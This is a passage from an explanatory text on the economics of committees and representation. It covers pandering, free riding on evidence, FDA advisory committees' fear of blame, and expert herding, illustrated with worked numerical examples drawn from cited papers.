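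Some evidence casts doubt on how much reelection affects public votes. Matsusaka (2025) compared 4,192 roll-call votes on 33 laws in ten American states with opinion in the legislators' districts, as measured by referendum returns. Legislators voted with the majority in their district 66% of the time, and their own ideology explained their votes better than their constituents' opinions did. Matsusaka found no reliable connection between how competitive legislators' elections were and how closely they followed district opinion, although we would expect one if fear of defeat drove these votes. He also found no reliable connection with term limits, media attention or party pressure.

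He concludes that representation depends mainly on voters selecting legislators who share their ideology, and finds little support for theories based on reelection incentives. This weakens the case for hiding votes to prevent pandering, at least on questions like these. The study does not directly test Gibbs's model, because the votes were public and nobody recorded what legislators privately thought would work. A legislator who votes with the district may sincerely agree with it.

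### What pandering costs in a larger group

The more members there are, the more evidence pandering can waste. Let every member now have evidence of accuracy q = 0.75, with the popular policy still right with probability 0.6. Suppose that a member whose evidence favours the unpopular policy suppresses it with probability s and reports in favour of the popular policy instead. Members whose evidence favours the popular policy always say so. A simple majority of the reports is then right with these probabilities:

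| Members | Honest, s = 0 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 | All pander, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.720 | 0.675 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.844 | 0.797 | 0.701 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 0.897 | 0.838 | 0.700 | 0.600 |
| 11 | 0.966 | 0.894 | 0.677 | 0.600 |
| 101 | above 0.999 | about 0.99 | about 0.60 | 0.600 |

When every member panders, accuracy falls by 15 percentage points with one member, 24 with three and 30 with five. The loss approaches 40 points in a very large group, because honest members would almost always reach the right decision together, while panderers are right only as often as popular opinion.

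Partial pandering can be almost as harmful. When the unpopular policy is right, a proportion q of the members have evidence for it, and a proportion q(1 − s) report that evidence. In a large group the unpopular policy therefore wins a simple majority only if

q(1 − s) > 1/2, or equivalently s < 1 − 1/(2q).

For q = 0.75 the threshold is one third. If members suppress unpopular evidence less often than that, a large group is almost always right. Above the threshold, the group almost always chooses the popular policy, and its accuracy falls to 0.60. Better evidence raises the threshold only a little, to 0.44 for q = 0.9. The threshold cannot exceed one half, because even a group of infallible members will reject the right policy when it is unpopular if more than half of them conceal what they know.

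At s = 0.5, accuracy peaks at about 0.70 with three or five members and then declines. Small groups sometimes choose the right unpopular policy because, by chance, enough members report their evidence. This happens less often in large groups. Larger groups do better if s falls as the group grows, as Gibbs's result suggests it might. If s is 0.5 for a lone official and 0.2 for each member of a group of eleven, accuracy rises from 0.675 to 0.894, whereas with s fixed at 0.5 it would hardly change.

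### Correcting for pandering with a lower cutoff

Members who suppress some of their evidence still reveal the rest. At s = 0.5, unpopular reports make up 37.5% of all reports in a large group when the unpopular policy is right, and 12.5% when it is wrong. Under simple majority rule, the unpopular policy loses in both cases because both figures are below one half. An evaluator who knows s can instead set a lower threshold, such as 25%, and adopt the unpopular policy whenever its share of reports exceeds it. With enough members, this rule almost always selects the right policy.

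In a smaller group, the evaluator has to weigh the reports more carefully. A report for the unpopular policy is three times as likely when that policy is right, because nobody in the model supports it without evidence. A report for the popular policy may come from a panderer, so it is only 0.875/0.625 = 1.4 times as likely when that policy is right. Each report for the unpopular policy multiplies the odds that the unpopular policy is right by 3, and each report for the popular policy divides those odds by 1.4. Starting from odds of 0.4/0.6, the evaluator should adopt the unpopular policy if at least two of five members, or at least three of eleven, report in its favour.

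These cutoffs raise accuracy from 0.700 to 0.775 in the group of five and from 0.677 to 0.848 in the group of eleven. Eleven members who suppress half of their unpopular evidence are then about as useful as three honest ones. The cutoff cannot recover the suppressed evidence, but it prevents popular reports from getting too much weight.

An evaluator who overestimates pandering can end up rejecting the popular policy when it is right. Even then, 25% of honest members' reports favor the unpopular policy, because their evidence misleads them that often. With a cutoff of exactly 25%, an honest group would therefore reject the right popular policy about half the time. In a large group, a cutoff of 30% avoids this and still works for any s below 0.6. The evaluator needs only a rough idea of how much members pander, as long as she has a good estimate of q and the members' errors are independent.

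Members may also change their behaviour once they know the cutoff. If a few unpopular reports are now enough for the group to adopt an unpopular policy, a member who wants to avoid that result has a new reason to withhold an unpopular report. Voters cannot apply the correction themselves because they do not see the reports. A chair could apply it, or the legislature could write a lower cutoff into its rules, but members would have to accept that a minority can sometimes prevail.

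### Who pays for the evidence

The analysis so far assumes that members receive their evidence without effort. Real legislators have to read reports and question witnesses, and a member whose vote rarely decides the outcome has less reason to do so. This is the main objection to relying on shared responsibility. In *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, Mukhopadhaya (2003) argues that jurors in a larger jury have less incentive to follow the evidence in court, and that the probability of a correct verdict may fall as a result.

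To separate this problem from pandering, let the two options be equally likely. Each member wants the right decision and can pay for evidence that is right 75% of the time, while a member who does not pay votes at random. The cost is a fraction of what a right decision is worth to that member. Evidence improves the decision only when the others are evenly split, and then it raises the chance of being right from 0.5 to 0.75. A member will therefore pay only if

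cost ≤ 0.25 × the probability that the others split evenly.

If all the other members are informed, they split evenly with probability 0.375 in a body of three, 0.21 in a body of five and 0.06 in a body of eleven. Everyone will therefore pay only if the cost is at most 0.094, 0.053 and 0.015, respectively. Above these limits, some members will stop paying. Their random votes make an even split more likely, so evidence becomes more valuable to the rest. In the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, each member pays with a probability that makes paying and not paying equally attractive, unless the cost is so high that nobody pays.

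| Members | Accuracy, cost = 0.03 | Accuracy, cost = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| 5 | 0.897 | 0.746 |
| 7 | 0.929 | 0.500 |
| 11 | 0.901 | 0.500 |
| 45 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

When evidence costs 0.08, five members decide worse than three, and seven do no better than a coin toss. When it costs 0.03, the best size is seven. Decisions then get gradually worse as the body grows, until at 45 members nobody acquires evidence. *Voting with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim, 2015) likewise describes free riding as working against the benefit of combining evidence when the cost of evidence is fixed.

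These declines depend on everyone behaving alike. *A note on: jury size and the free rider problem* (Spencer, Levine and Bag, 2006) shows that jurors can also coordinate on equally plausible equilibria in which they play different roles. Accuracy then reaches a maximum at a particular size and stays there as the jury grows. In the example with a cost of 0.08, three members can study the evidence while the others split evenly between the options, so their votes cancel out. Any body with an odd number of members, three or more, is then right 84.4% of the time. Legislatures have an advantage over juries in assigning roles because they can give subjects to specialised committees, though the extra members still contribute nothing to that decision.

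The voting rule affects effort too. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025) cites a 2004 result by Persico that rules requiring large majorities are often a poor choice because they discourage members from acquiring information. The best rule depends on how precise the available evidence is. Gerardi and Yariv found in 2008 that the best committee size depends on both the precision and the cost of evidence.

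Shared responsibility is therefore most useful when evidence reaches members whether they look for it or not, or when gathering it takes little effort compared with what each member has at stake in the decision. When evidence is hard to gather, a small body does better unless a few members can be relied on to gather it. If there is a popular policy, members who skip the evidence may support that policy. Their votes cannot be distinguished from pandering, and the earlier table applies with s equal to the proportion of members who did not look.

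### When a lobbyist supplies the evidence

Akkar proves that, in one setting, letting the most demanding member decide alone is better than using any committee. All members want to approve good policies and block bad ones, but some require more certainty than others before they will approve. A lobbyist wants approval whether the policy is good or bad, and can commit in advance to a public test of it. Members can then pay for private evidence before they vote.

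Suppose everyone thinks the policy is good with probability 0.6, and the most demanding member will approve it without further inquiry only if that probability reaches 0.8. The lobbyist can design a test that good policies always pass and bad ones pass 37.5% of the time. A pass raises the probability to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.375) = 0.8, which is just enough, and a failure proves the policy is bad. The decision is right 85% of the time, and nobody has to acquire private evidence. If the member required a probability of 0.9, the lobbyist would have to use a stricter test, and the decision would be right 93% of the time.

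Sharing the decision among several members cannot improve on this. Each would value private evidence less because it might not affect the outcome, so the lobbyist could persuade them with a weaker test. But the members in this model do not seek reelection. A lone decision-maker who did would be solely responsible for an unpopular choice, and pandering is most tempting in that situation in Gibbs's model. Giving one person the decision is therefore safest when that person's job does not depend on the decision's popularity.

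### Two incumbents in one district

In many countries, several legislators represent the same district, so the same voters judge them together. *Electoral Accountability in Multi-Member Districts* (Buisseret and Prato, 2017) models two incumbents from one party whose leaders want to pass a bill. Each incumbent privately learns whether the bill will benefit the district and then votes in public. An incumbent may care only about the district's interests or may also want the bill to pass for its own sake.

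In a district with a single seat, this gives legislators a reason to oppose useful bills. Suppose a bill's value to the district is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and an incumbent who favours the party's agenda adds 0.5 to that value. Without elections, an incumbent who shared the district's interests would oppose the bill half the time, and one who favoured the agenda would oppose it a quarter of the time. If voters initially think the two types equally likely, a vote against the bill raises the probability that the incumbent shares their interests to 0.67, and a vote for it lowers the probability to 0.40. An incumbent who shares the district's interests may therefore oppose a mildly beneficial bill to show independence from the party, which Buisseret and Prato call obstructionism.

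Now suppose the district has two seats and each party offers a list of two candidates, ranked by its leaders. Voters choose between the lists and cannot vote for individual candidates. Under the D'Hondt method, a party needs two thirds of the vote to win both seats. If it gets between one third and two thirds, it wins one seat, which goes to the candidate at the top of its list. An incumbent who wants the top place has a reason to please the leaders, and may support their bill even when it harms the district.

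The shared list also changes how the incumbents affect one another. If one opposes the bill, the colleague who supported it may seem to be serving the party, and voters may think less of the whole list. An incumbent who opposes the bill can then lose votes as well as the leaders' favour. Moderate pressure of this kind helps voters by discouraging opposition to good bills, but too much makes legislators approve bad ones.

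The balance depends on how large a lead a party needs to win both seats. Buisseret and Prato find that legislators can be more accountable in two-seat districts than in single-seat districts, but only when the required lead is positive and not too large. Under the Sainte-Laguë method, a party needs three quarters of the vote to win both seats, so the order in which it ranks its candidates matters over a wider range of results than under D'Hondt.

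Single-seat districts are always better at replacing legislators who do not share the district's interests. This is because voters in two-seat districts respond more to party loyalty and other considerations unrelated to how well the incumbents serve them, not because leaders control the list. A second incumbent can therefore improve decisions before the election but make the election worse at selecting legislators.

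### The best number of representatives

In *A Mathematical Model For Optimal Decisions In A Representative Democracy*, Magdon-Ismail and Xia (2018) leave out reelection and ask how many representatives a population should have. In one of their examples, voters' accuracies are spread evenly between 0 and 0.99. The average is 0.495, so a large electorate voting directly is almost certain to be wrong. But if voters form groups of five and each group sends its most accurate member, the representatives' average accuracy is 0.99 × 5/6 = 0.825, and a large assembly of them is almost certain to be right.

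Dividing voters into larger groups produces more accurate representatives, but fewer of them. Magdon-Ismail and Xia prove that if the cost of voting is fixed, then under mild conditions the best group size stays below a constant, however large the population. The number of representatives should therefore grow in proportion to the population.

The reason is that, with L independent representatives of accuracy μ above one half, the probability that at least half of them are wrong is at most [4μ(1 − μ)]ᴸᐟ². This standard bound falls exponentially as L grows, while enlarging an already large group raises μ very little. In the example, the bound is smallest with groups of six, whatever the size of the population. A population of 600 would then send 100 representatives with an average accuracy of 0.849, and their majority would be wrong less than once in 100 trillion decisions. Five representatives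 from groups of 120 would each have an average accuracy of 0.982, but their majority would be wrong about once in 17,000 decisions. In practice, any error the representatives shared would matter far more than this difference.

Such tiny error rates rarely justify the cost of the extra representatives needed to reach them. When the cost of an assembly grows as a power of its size and the benefit of a right decision grows as a power of the population, the best number of representatives grows no faster than the logarithm of the population. Each new representative removes a similar fraction of the remaining risk, so a few more are enough even when much more is at stake. If the number grew in proportion to the logarithm, a country of a million people would need about twice as many representatives as a town of a thousand.

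Reelection would change these calculations, because representatives' accuracy would then depend on the size of the assembly as well as on the group that chose them. A larger assembly could encourage pandering if votes are public, and could discourage members from gathering evidence if doing so takes effort. The model also assumes that each group can recognise its best member. If groups chose at random, the representatives in the example would be right only 49.5% of the time, and a large assembly would almost always be wrong. A constituency that sees only the legislature's joint decisions has much less information for making this choice than a household, which may know which of its members is best informed. The privacy that encourages legislators to share their evidence in Gibbs's model would also make it harder for voters to identify and choose the legislators with useful evidence.

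## Drug advisory committees and experts who fear being wrong

In Gibbs's legislature, members pander less as their number grows because voters cannot see who supported what. Many expert committees, however, vote in public, so critics can blame individual members for a decision that turns out badly.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it in the United States. The agency can first consult an advisory committee of outside experts, most of them physicians and professors of medicine. They discuss the company's studies and then all vote at once on whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The vote does not bind the FDA, but the agency followed it about 90% of the time between 2008 and 2013, according to *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* (Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek, 2014).

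They also describe the risk to a member who supports a harmful drug. Posicor, a drug for high blood pressure, caused more than 140 deaths after a committee supported it. Newspapers, including one whose article won a Pulitzer Prize, criticized the members who had voted for it but not those who had voted against it. A member who helps reject a good drug runs much less risk, because a drug that never reaches patients leaves little evidence that it would have helped them.

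### The personal cost of a vote for approval

In the model, all members want the right decision, but those who vote for a harmful drug also suffer a personal loss, K, if the committee approves it.

| Outcome | Member who voted yes | Member who voted no |
|---|---|---|
| The committee rejects the drug | 0 | 0 |
| The committee approves a good drug | W | W |
| The committee approves a harmful drug | −C − K | −C |

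Midjord and colleagues call K a "disesteem" payoff. It may be public criticism or simply guilt.

Members form their opinions from the same clinical trials. Someone who read those trials without error would reach a verdict for or against the drug. Each member's opinion matches that verdict with some probability, independently of the others. The verdict itself may be wrong, for instance because the trials missed a rare side effect. Pooling the opinions of a very large committee would reveal the verdict, but not whether it is correct.

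For a numerical example, suppose that good and harmful drugs are equally common, the verdict is right 90% of the time, and each opinion matches the verdict 75% of the time. One member alone is then right with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Let W = C = 1, so that K is measured against how much a member cares about the decision, and let the majority decide. A member with a favourable opinion will vote yes only if

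W × P(decisive, drug good) − C × P(decisive, drug harmful) ≥ K × P(approved, drug harmful).

A member's vote is decisive when the other members split evenly, and the left side includes only those cases. The right side includes every case in which the committee approves a harmful drug with this member's support, even the many in which it would have approved the drug without that support.

In a committee of 13, about the average for the FDA, one vote is decisive about 4% of the time if everyone else votes honestly. In those cases, a drug that the member favours is good with probability 0.7. The left side is therefore 0.04 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.016. The probability on the right is 0.086, so an honest yes vote is worthwhile only if K is at most 0.19. The limit on K is 1.33 for a lone expert, 0.65 in a committee of five and 0.03 in a committee of 25.

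Above the limit, some members with favourable opinions vote no. This brings the yes and no votes closer to an even split, so each vote is more likely to be decisive, until members with favourable opinions are indifferent between voting yes and no. These are the resulting probabilities of a right decision:

| Members | K = 0 | K = 0.1 | K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
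| 13 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 25 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| 1,001 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| 10,001 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

A committee of three or more always has another equilibrium in which everyone votes no, because a single yes vote would not change the decision. Midjord and colleagues prove that, when K is positive and members with the same opinion behave alike, there is at most one other equilibrium. The table uses that equilibrium when K is positive and honest voting when K = 0.

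### Why a large enough committee always rejects

Members can make their votes more influential by voting "no" more often, but only up to a point. Even if every other member voted by tossing a fair coin, the chance of an even split, making a member's vote decisive, would be about 0.8/√n. A member with a favourable opinion puts the probability of a favourable verdict at 0.75. If the verdict is favourable, a decisive "yes" vote is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, so the left side of the condition cannot exceed 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.8/√n = 0.48/√n.

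The risk of blame has no such tendency to shrink. Suppose the committee approves a drug with probability δ when the verdict is favourable. A member who votes yes then helps to approve a harmful drug with probability at least 0.75 × 0.1 × δ = 0.075δ, however many others there are. Members will vote yes only if 0.48/√n is at least 0.075Kδ, which means that

n ≤ 41/(Kδ)².

For any positive K and δ, a large enough committee breaks this limit. As the committee grows, δ must therefore fall towards zero, and the committee eventually rejects almost every drug, including those that nearly all its members privately favour. Approving drugs against the verdict would expose members to even more blame. Accuracy falls to 0.50 because half the drugs are harmful and the committee is right to reject them.

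The committee size at which approvals collapse depends heavily on K. When K = 1, a committee of more than about 160 members cannot approve even half of the drugs that the verdict favours. When K = 0.1, the limit is about 16,000. Dividing K by ten multiplies the limit by a hundred, so the theorem alone is no reason to worry about a committee of 13 whose members hardly fear blame. But K measures the fear of blame relative to how much a member cares about the decision, and some people could easily care more about a front-page accusation than about the decision.

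Members of a large committee may also share the blame, so each suffers less. Midjord and colleagues show that the committee still ends up rejecting everything if K falls more slowly than 1/√n. The largest possible chance of casting a decisive vote also falls at the rate 1/√n. If K fell in proportion to 1/n, the limit above would no longer constrain large committees. Discussion before the vote doesn't solve the problem under majority rule either. Members who have pooled their opinions may all agree that the drug should pass, yet each would still prefer that the others cast the yes votes.

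### If the pooled evidence cannot be wrong

The result changes if the verdict is always right. A large committee that votes honestly then almost never approves a harmful drug, so its members have little to fear from voting yes. The few wrongful approvals tend to pass by narrow majorities, and in a large committee they are only about 1.5 times as likely as an even split among the other members. The chance of blame therefore shrinks as fast as the chance of casting a decisive vote. In the example, honest voting remains an equilibrium at every size if K is below

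(0.75 − 0.25)/(0.25 × 1.5) = 1.33,

and the committee's accuracy tends to 1, as in Condorcet's theorem.

Midjord and colleagues stress that this is fragile. Any chance that the verdict is wrong, however small, sets a minimum risk for anyone who votes for an approved drug, so a large enough committee will again reject everything. But better evidence helps committees of realistic size a great deal. If the verdict were wrong 1% of the time instead of 10%, the limit for K = 1 would rise from about 160 members to about 25,000.

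### What the FDA votes show

Midjord and colleagues collected the minutes of 174 meetings held between January 2008 and August 2013 to see whether larger committees are more cautious in practice. At these meetings, 21 committees voted on whether to approve a drug, medical device or blood product, with 3 to 26 voting members present. On average, 64% of the votes favoured approval.

The paper uses ordinary least squares to fit a straight line relating the share of yes votes to the number of voters. Each additional voter was associated with a fall of 1.3 percentage points in that share (written as 1.3 percent in the paper). The fitted share falls from roughly 77% in the smallest committee to 48% in the largest. The estimate is imprecise. If size had no effect, chance alone would produce a slope at least this far from zero about 8% of the time. Size accounts for only about 2% of the variation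 in the votes.

This regression cannot show that size causes caution, because the FDA did not set the sizes at random. The committee for skin and eye drugs had 15 permanent seats and the one for arthritis drugs had 11. If companies submitted weaker drugs to the skin and eye committee, it would approve less often even if its members ignored the risk of blame. When Midjord and colleagues allowed for differences between committees, the estimate fell to 0.9 points per member and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.29).

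Comparing meetings of the same committee does not settle the matter either. The FDA invited temporary members, who made up 60% of the voters on average, and it may have invited more of them when a drug looked risky. Midjord and colleagues checked whether meetings with a higher proportion of invited members produced fewer yes votes, and found that they produced slightly more. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The proportion of invited members is also a poor measure of committee size, since some of them may only have filled vacant seats.

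In the example with K = 1, the expected share of yes votes falls by about 9 percentage points between three and 25 members. The fitted line for the FDA falls about three times as far over the same range, so either blame has a stronger influence on FDA committees than in the example, or something else explains much of the decline. A lower approval rate is not necessarily worse, because judging whether large committees make more mistakes would require knowing how many of the drugs they rejected were good, which cannot be determined from the votes.

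### Experts who keep an argument to themselves

An expert who fears being wrong may also stay silent before the vote. In *On the drawbacks of large committees*, Hahn (2017) models experts who care about their careers. Each may find an argument that bears on the decision, without being sure it is sound, and must choose between staying silent and trying to be the first to present it. Hahn shows that experts are more reluctant to speak in larger committees because others may have found the same argument, and that this effect can be strong enough to make a small committee best. In *On the Optimal Size of Committees of Experts*, Hahn (2012) finds that a small committee may still be better than a single expert.

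A simpler calculation, with a fixed cost of speaking in place of Hahn's career concerns, shows how duplicate arguments can have both effects. Suppose the committee needs to hear a particular argument, and each expert finds it with probability f, independently of the others. Let c be the expected damage to an expert's reputation from presenting an argument that may be unsound, as a fraction of what it is worth to that expert for the committee to hear it. Speaking makes a difference only if nobody else presents the argument, so an expert who has found it will speak only if

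P(nobody else presents it) ≥ c.

Let f = 0.5 and c = 0.4. In a committee of two, the other expert misses the argument half the time, so speaking is worth the risk. In a committee of three, if the other two always spoke up, both would miss the argument only 25% of the time, which is too seldom to justify the risk. Each expert therefore sometimes stays silent, speaking just often enough that the others are indifferent between speaking and staying silent.

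| Experts | Chance that an expert who has the argument speaks | Chance that the committee hears it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 75% |
| 3 | 74% | 75% |
| 5 | 41% | 68% |
| 10 | 19% | 64% |
| Very many | near 0% | 60% |

Once experts hold back, the committee hears the argument with probability 1 − cⁿᐟ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾, which falls towards 1 − c as n grows. In a very large committee, almost everyone relies on somebody else to speak, much as members of a large legislature rely on others to gather evidence. Two or three experts are more likely than one to find the argument and more willing than ten to present it, so they do better than either.

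A small committee is best here only if experts often find the same argument and risk a lot by presenting it. If each expert finds it 10% of the time, duplicates are rarer and the best size rises to ten. If c is 0.01, even a very large committee hears the argument 99% of the time, so keeping it small gains little. If c is above 1, nobody speaks, whatever the committee's size.

### Ways to make experts less cautious

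Smaller committees reduce both problems but have less evidence. In the drug example with K = 1, committees of 13 to 15 members are the most accurate, making the right decision 84% of the time. A large committee could reach 90% if its members did not fear blame. Choosing the right size requires some idea of K, which members have no reason to reveal.

A more surprising remedy is to require unanimity. If members pool their opinions before voting and a drug passes only if everyone votes yes, every yes vote is decisive, so nobody can leave the others to take the blame. Midjord and colleagues prove that the committee can then make the same decisions as a single expert who had all its evidence and faced the same blame. With K = 1, this expert would approve any drug with at least a 2/3 probability of being good. A committee of 13 would be right 88% of the time, as often as if its members did not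 fear blame.

Unanimity also makes members more willing to share their opinions truthfully. An earlier version of *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* (Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek, 2013) points out that under other rules, a member may exaggerate the case for a drug so that colleagues will vote for it. But unanimity lets one stubborn or mistaken member block a good drug. It also works badly when members don't exchange opinions. If 13 members each voted on their own opinion, they would all vote yes for only about 2% of the drugs that the verdict favours.

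Requiring a larger majority, short of unanimity, can also increase approvals. When approval takes more votes, a yes vote is less likely to contribute to a wrongful approval, and a member whose vote is decisive can infer that more colleagues think the drug is good. This sometimes encourages enough extra yes votes to outweigh the higher threshold. But if the required fraction is fixed anywhere short of unanimity, a large enough committee still rejects every drug.

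Critics could also blame members for opposing good drugs. A later version of *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* (Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek, 2015) adds a penalty for voting against a drug that the committee approves and that turns out well. In a very large committee, only the ratio of the two penalties matters. In the example, the committee rejects everything if the penalty for supporting a harmful drug is more than 0.9/0.1 = 9 times the penalty for opposing a good one. Just below that ratio, the committee can follow the verdict almost perfectly, although rejecting everything is still an equilibrium.

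If the second penalty is too large, the committee becomes reckless. At a ratio of three to one, it approves 8% of the drugs that the verdict is against and its accuracy is 87%, while with equal penalties it approves a third of them and its accuracy is 77%. Whoever sets the penalties therefore needs to know how often the pooled evidence misleads. Colleagues and newspapers impose most of the blame, and they are unlikely to coordinate on the right ratio.

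Secret votes would remove the part of K that comes from public criticism, but not the part that comes from guilt. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2016) offers some experimental support for secrecy. It studies committees whose members have career concerns, under three levels of transparency. In the laboratory, transparency made groups worse at combining their information, both in discussion and in voting, largely as the paper's model had predicted. Members in that model want to appear competent, whereas members of a drug committee may mainly want to avoid blame for a disaster, so the experiment does not show how much secrecy would change votes on drugs.

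As in a legislature, secrecy also makes it harder to tell which members to keep, and it may affect who is willing to serve. In *Committee Design with Endogenous Participation*, Hahn (2013) models experts who privately know their own ability and decide whether to join a committee. He finds that transparency raises the quality of those who join. A plausible reason is that able experts have more to gain when others can see how each member performed. The FDA could keep individual votes from the public but record them to help it decide whom to reappoint. But members who wanted to be reappointed would then have a reason to vote as they thought the agency wished.

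## Experts who report separately and experts who confer first

Members of a drug committee may fear blame for one kind of mistake, but many other advisors, such as consultants and economic forecasters, mainly want to look competent because clients rehire those who do. Anyone who consults several of them must decide whether to let them talk to each other before they report. Academic journals keep referees apart and anonymous to each other, while governments often ask a panel for one shared recommendation. Keeping advisors apart helps preserve the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires, but it can also leave each advisor with evidence against popular opinion that is too weak for one person to defend.

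### Following popular opinion when the truth will come out

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Professional advice*, model an expert who does not know their own ability and cares only about seeming well informed. An evaluator hears the expert's report, later learns the truth, and compares the two. The expert may pander even though the evaluator always learns the truth, whereas the elected official in the earlier example stopped pandering when the chance that voters would learn the result was high enough.

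Take the advisors from the first reputation example, whose evidence has an average accuracy of q = 0.65 and whose reputation moves from 0.5 to 0.615 after a correct report and to 0.286 after a wrong one. Suppose everyone initially gives the popular option a probability of 0.7, and one expert's evidence points the other way. The unpopular option is then right with probability 0.195/(0.195 + 0.245) = 0.443. If the evaluator takes reports at face value, the expert can expect these reputations:

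- reporting the evidence: 0.443 × 0.615 + 0.557 × 0.286 = 0.432
- reporting the popular option: 0.557 × 0.615 + 0.443 × 0.286 = 0.469

The expert still thinks the popular option is more likely to be right, and wants to be on record supporting it. An evaluator who expects this learns nothing from a popular report and leaves the expert's reputation at 0.5, which makes pandering even more attractive. Economists call this reputational herding.

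If the popular option instead has a 0.6 probability of being right before the expert sees any evidence, the same evidence makes the unpopular option 55% likely to be right, and the expert does better by reporting it. The expert's better choice changes at 0.65, where popular opinion is as reliable as the expert's evidence. Above 0.65, no equilibrium has informative reports.

With one advisor and two options, herding doesn't harm the decision, because the evaluator should choose the popular option even after one honest report against it. Herding does harm when there are several advisors, because together they might have enough evidence to overturn popular opinion. Experts who report separately each weigh only their own evidence against that opinion, so each herds just as a single advisor would, no matter how many there are.

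*Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) describes another paper by Ottaviani and Sørensen, in which experts care about how they compare with their rivals. They report just as they would if they cared only about their own standing, because only an expert's own report affects that expert's reputation once the evaluator knows the truth, provided the experts' evidence is independent.

Even an informative report can convey only which way the evidence points, not how strongly. Ottaviani and Sørensen let the evidence vary continuously in strength and prove that an expert can credibly send at most two distinct messages. If the evaluator believed finer reports, the expert would overstate evidence that agreed with a strong popular opinion, or understate evidence when opinion was more evenly balanced.

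Asking experts to speak publicly, one after another, makes decisions worse. If the popular option has a 0.6 probability of being right, a first report in its favour raises that to 0.74. This exceeds 0.65, the accuracy of each expert's own evidence, so every later expert repeats the report whatever their evidence shows. Experts start repeating reports for the unpopular option only once those reports are two ahead. The final decision is right 72% of the time, however many experts are waiting to speak, whereas eleven experts who reported separately would be right 85% of the time.

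### When popular opinion is strong

In *Independent versus Collective Expertise*, Catonini, Kurbatov and Stepanov (2023) let the same kind of experts share their evidence privately and then send the evaluator one joint report. Each expert cares only about their own reputation and the report does not reveal who saw what, so the experts' interests do not conflict and they have no reason to mislead one another.

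When popular opinion is at 0.7, experts who report separately herd. If two experts compare notes first and find that both have evidence for the unpopular option, that option is 60% likely to be right. Each expert's expected reputation is 0.482 if they report this evidence and 0.462 if they conceal it, so they report it. The decision is then right 74% of the time, compared with 70% when the experts report separately.

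Two experts who confer and find that their evidence conflicts will not admit it. Their evidence is equally good, so it cancels out and leaves the probability that the popular option is right at 0.7. Admitting the conflict would tell the evaluator that one of them was wrong, whichever option turns out to be right. Claiming that both had evidence for the popular option would, if the evaluator believed it, give each an expected reputation of 0.517, compared with 0.451 for admitting the conflict. The joint report can therefore convey only whether both experts have evidence against the popular option.

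Two experts can overcome herding only up to a point. Catonini and colleagues show that they will report their shared contrary evidence if popular opinion is no stronger than

q²(2 − q) / (1 − q + q²),

which is 0.738 for q = 0.65. Two contrary pieces of evidence would justify choosing the unpopular option until popular opinion reached 0.775. Between the two figures, the experts know that the unpopular option is probably right but keep quiet. If they do not claim to agree against popular opinion, the evaluator cannot tell what either of them saw, so each may get some credit whichever option proves right.

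Conferring also helps the evaluator decide whom to keep when popular opinion is strong. Experts who report separately and herd all keep a reputation of 0.5, so the evaluator has no basis for choosing among them. When a pair that has conferred reports against popular opinion, both reputations rise if the pair was right and fall if it was wrong. But the two always have the same reputation, and the evaluator can only keep or replace them together.

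### When popular opinion is weak

When popular opinion is at 0.6, experts who report separately are honest, and the evaluator learns how many have evidence for each option. Two experts who confer first still hide it when their evidence conflicts. Catonini and colleagues conclude that separate reports are more informative whenever popular opinion is no stronger than a single expert's evidence.

This extra information does not always improve the decision. Suppose there are only two options and both errors are equally bad. The evaluator should choose the popular option whether two experts disagree or both support it, so she does not need to tell these cases apart. She is right 69.6% of the time whether the experts report separately or confer first.

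The difference matters if the evaluator can also postpone the decision or order another test. An earlier version of the paper, *Independent versus Collective Expertise* (Catonini, Kurbatov and Stepanov, 2019), includes such a safe option. Suppose it is worth 0.65 of a right decision, whichever of the other options is correct. With separate reports, the evaluator takes the safe option when the experts disagree, and her expected payoff is 0.718. With a joint report, she considers the popular option 69.5% likely to be correct unless both experts oppose it. She never takes the safe option, and her expected payoff is 0.696.

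Conferring therefore hides experts' doubts, which is a serious problem when the best response to doubt is to wait. Catonini and colleagues mention the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, where the final recommendation did not reveal that some experts thought the shuttle was not ready to fly.

The evaluator may learn everything from a pair of unequal ability if the better expert reports for both. This requires the weaker expert's evidence to be stronger than popular opinion, and the better expert's evidence to outweigh the two combined. For example, if popular opinion is 0.55 and the experts' accuracies are 0.6 and 0.8, the better expert's evidence multiplies the odds by 4, while popular opinion and the weaker expert's evidence together multiply them by only 1.8. The better expert can then admit that they disagreed, because the weaker one was probably wrong.

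### What changes as experts are added

The table gives the probability of a right decision between two options when q = 0.65. In the joint report, the group names the option it thinks is more likely to be right, given popular opinion and all its evidence.

| Experts | Popular opinion at 0.6, either arrangement | At 0.7, separate reports | At 0.7, joint report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
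| 2 | 0.696 | 0.700 | 0.741 |
| 3 | 0.718 | 0.700 | 0.752 |
| 11 | 0.851 | 0.700 | 0.865 |
| 101 | above 0.99 | 0.700 | above 0.99 |

When eleven experts report separately, the evaluator's accuracy falls from 85% to 70% as the reliability of popular opinion rises from 0.6 to 0.7, because the experts stop reporting what they know. A group that confers first avoids this problem, since enough shared evidence can convince its members that popular opinion is wrong.

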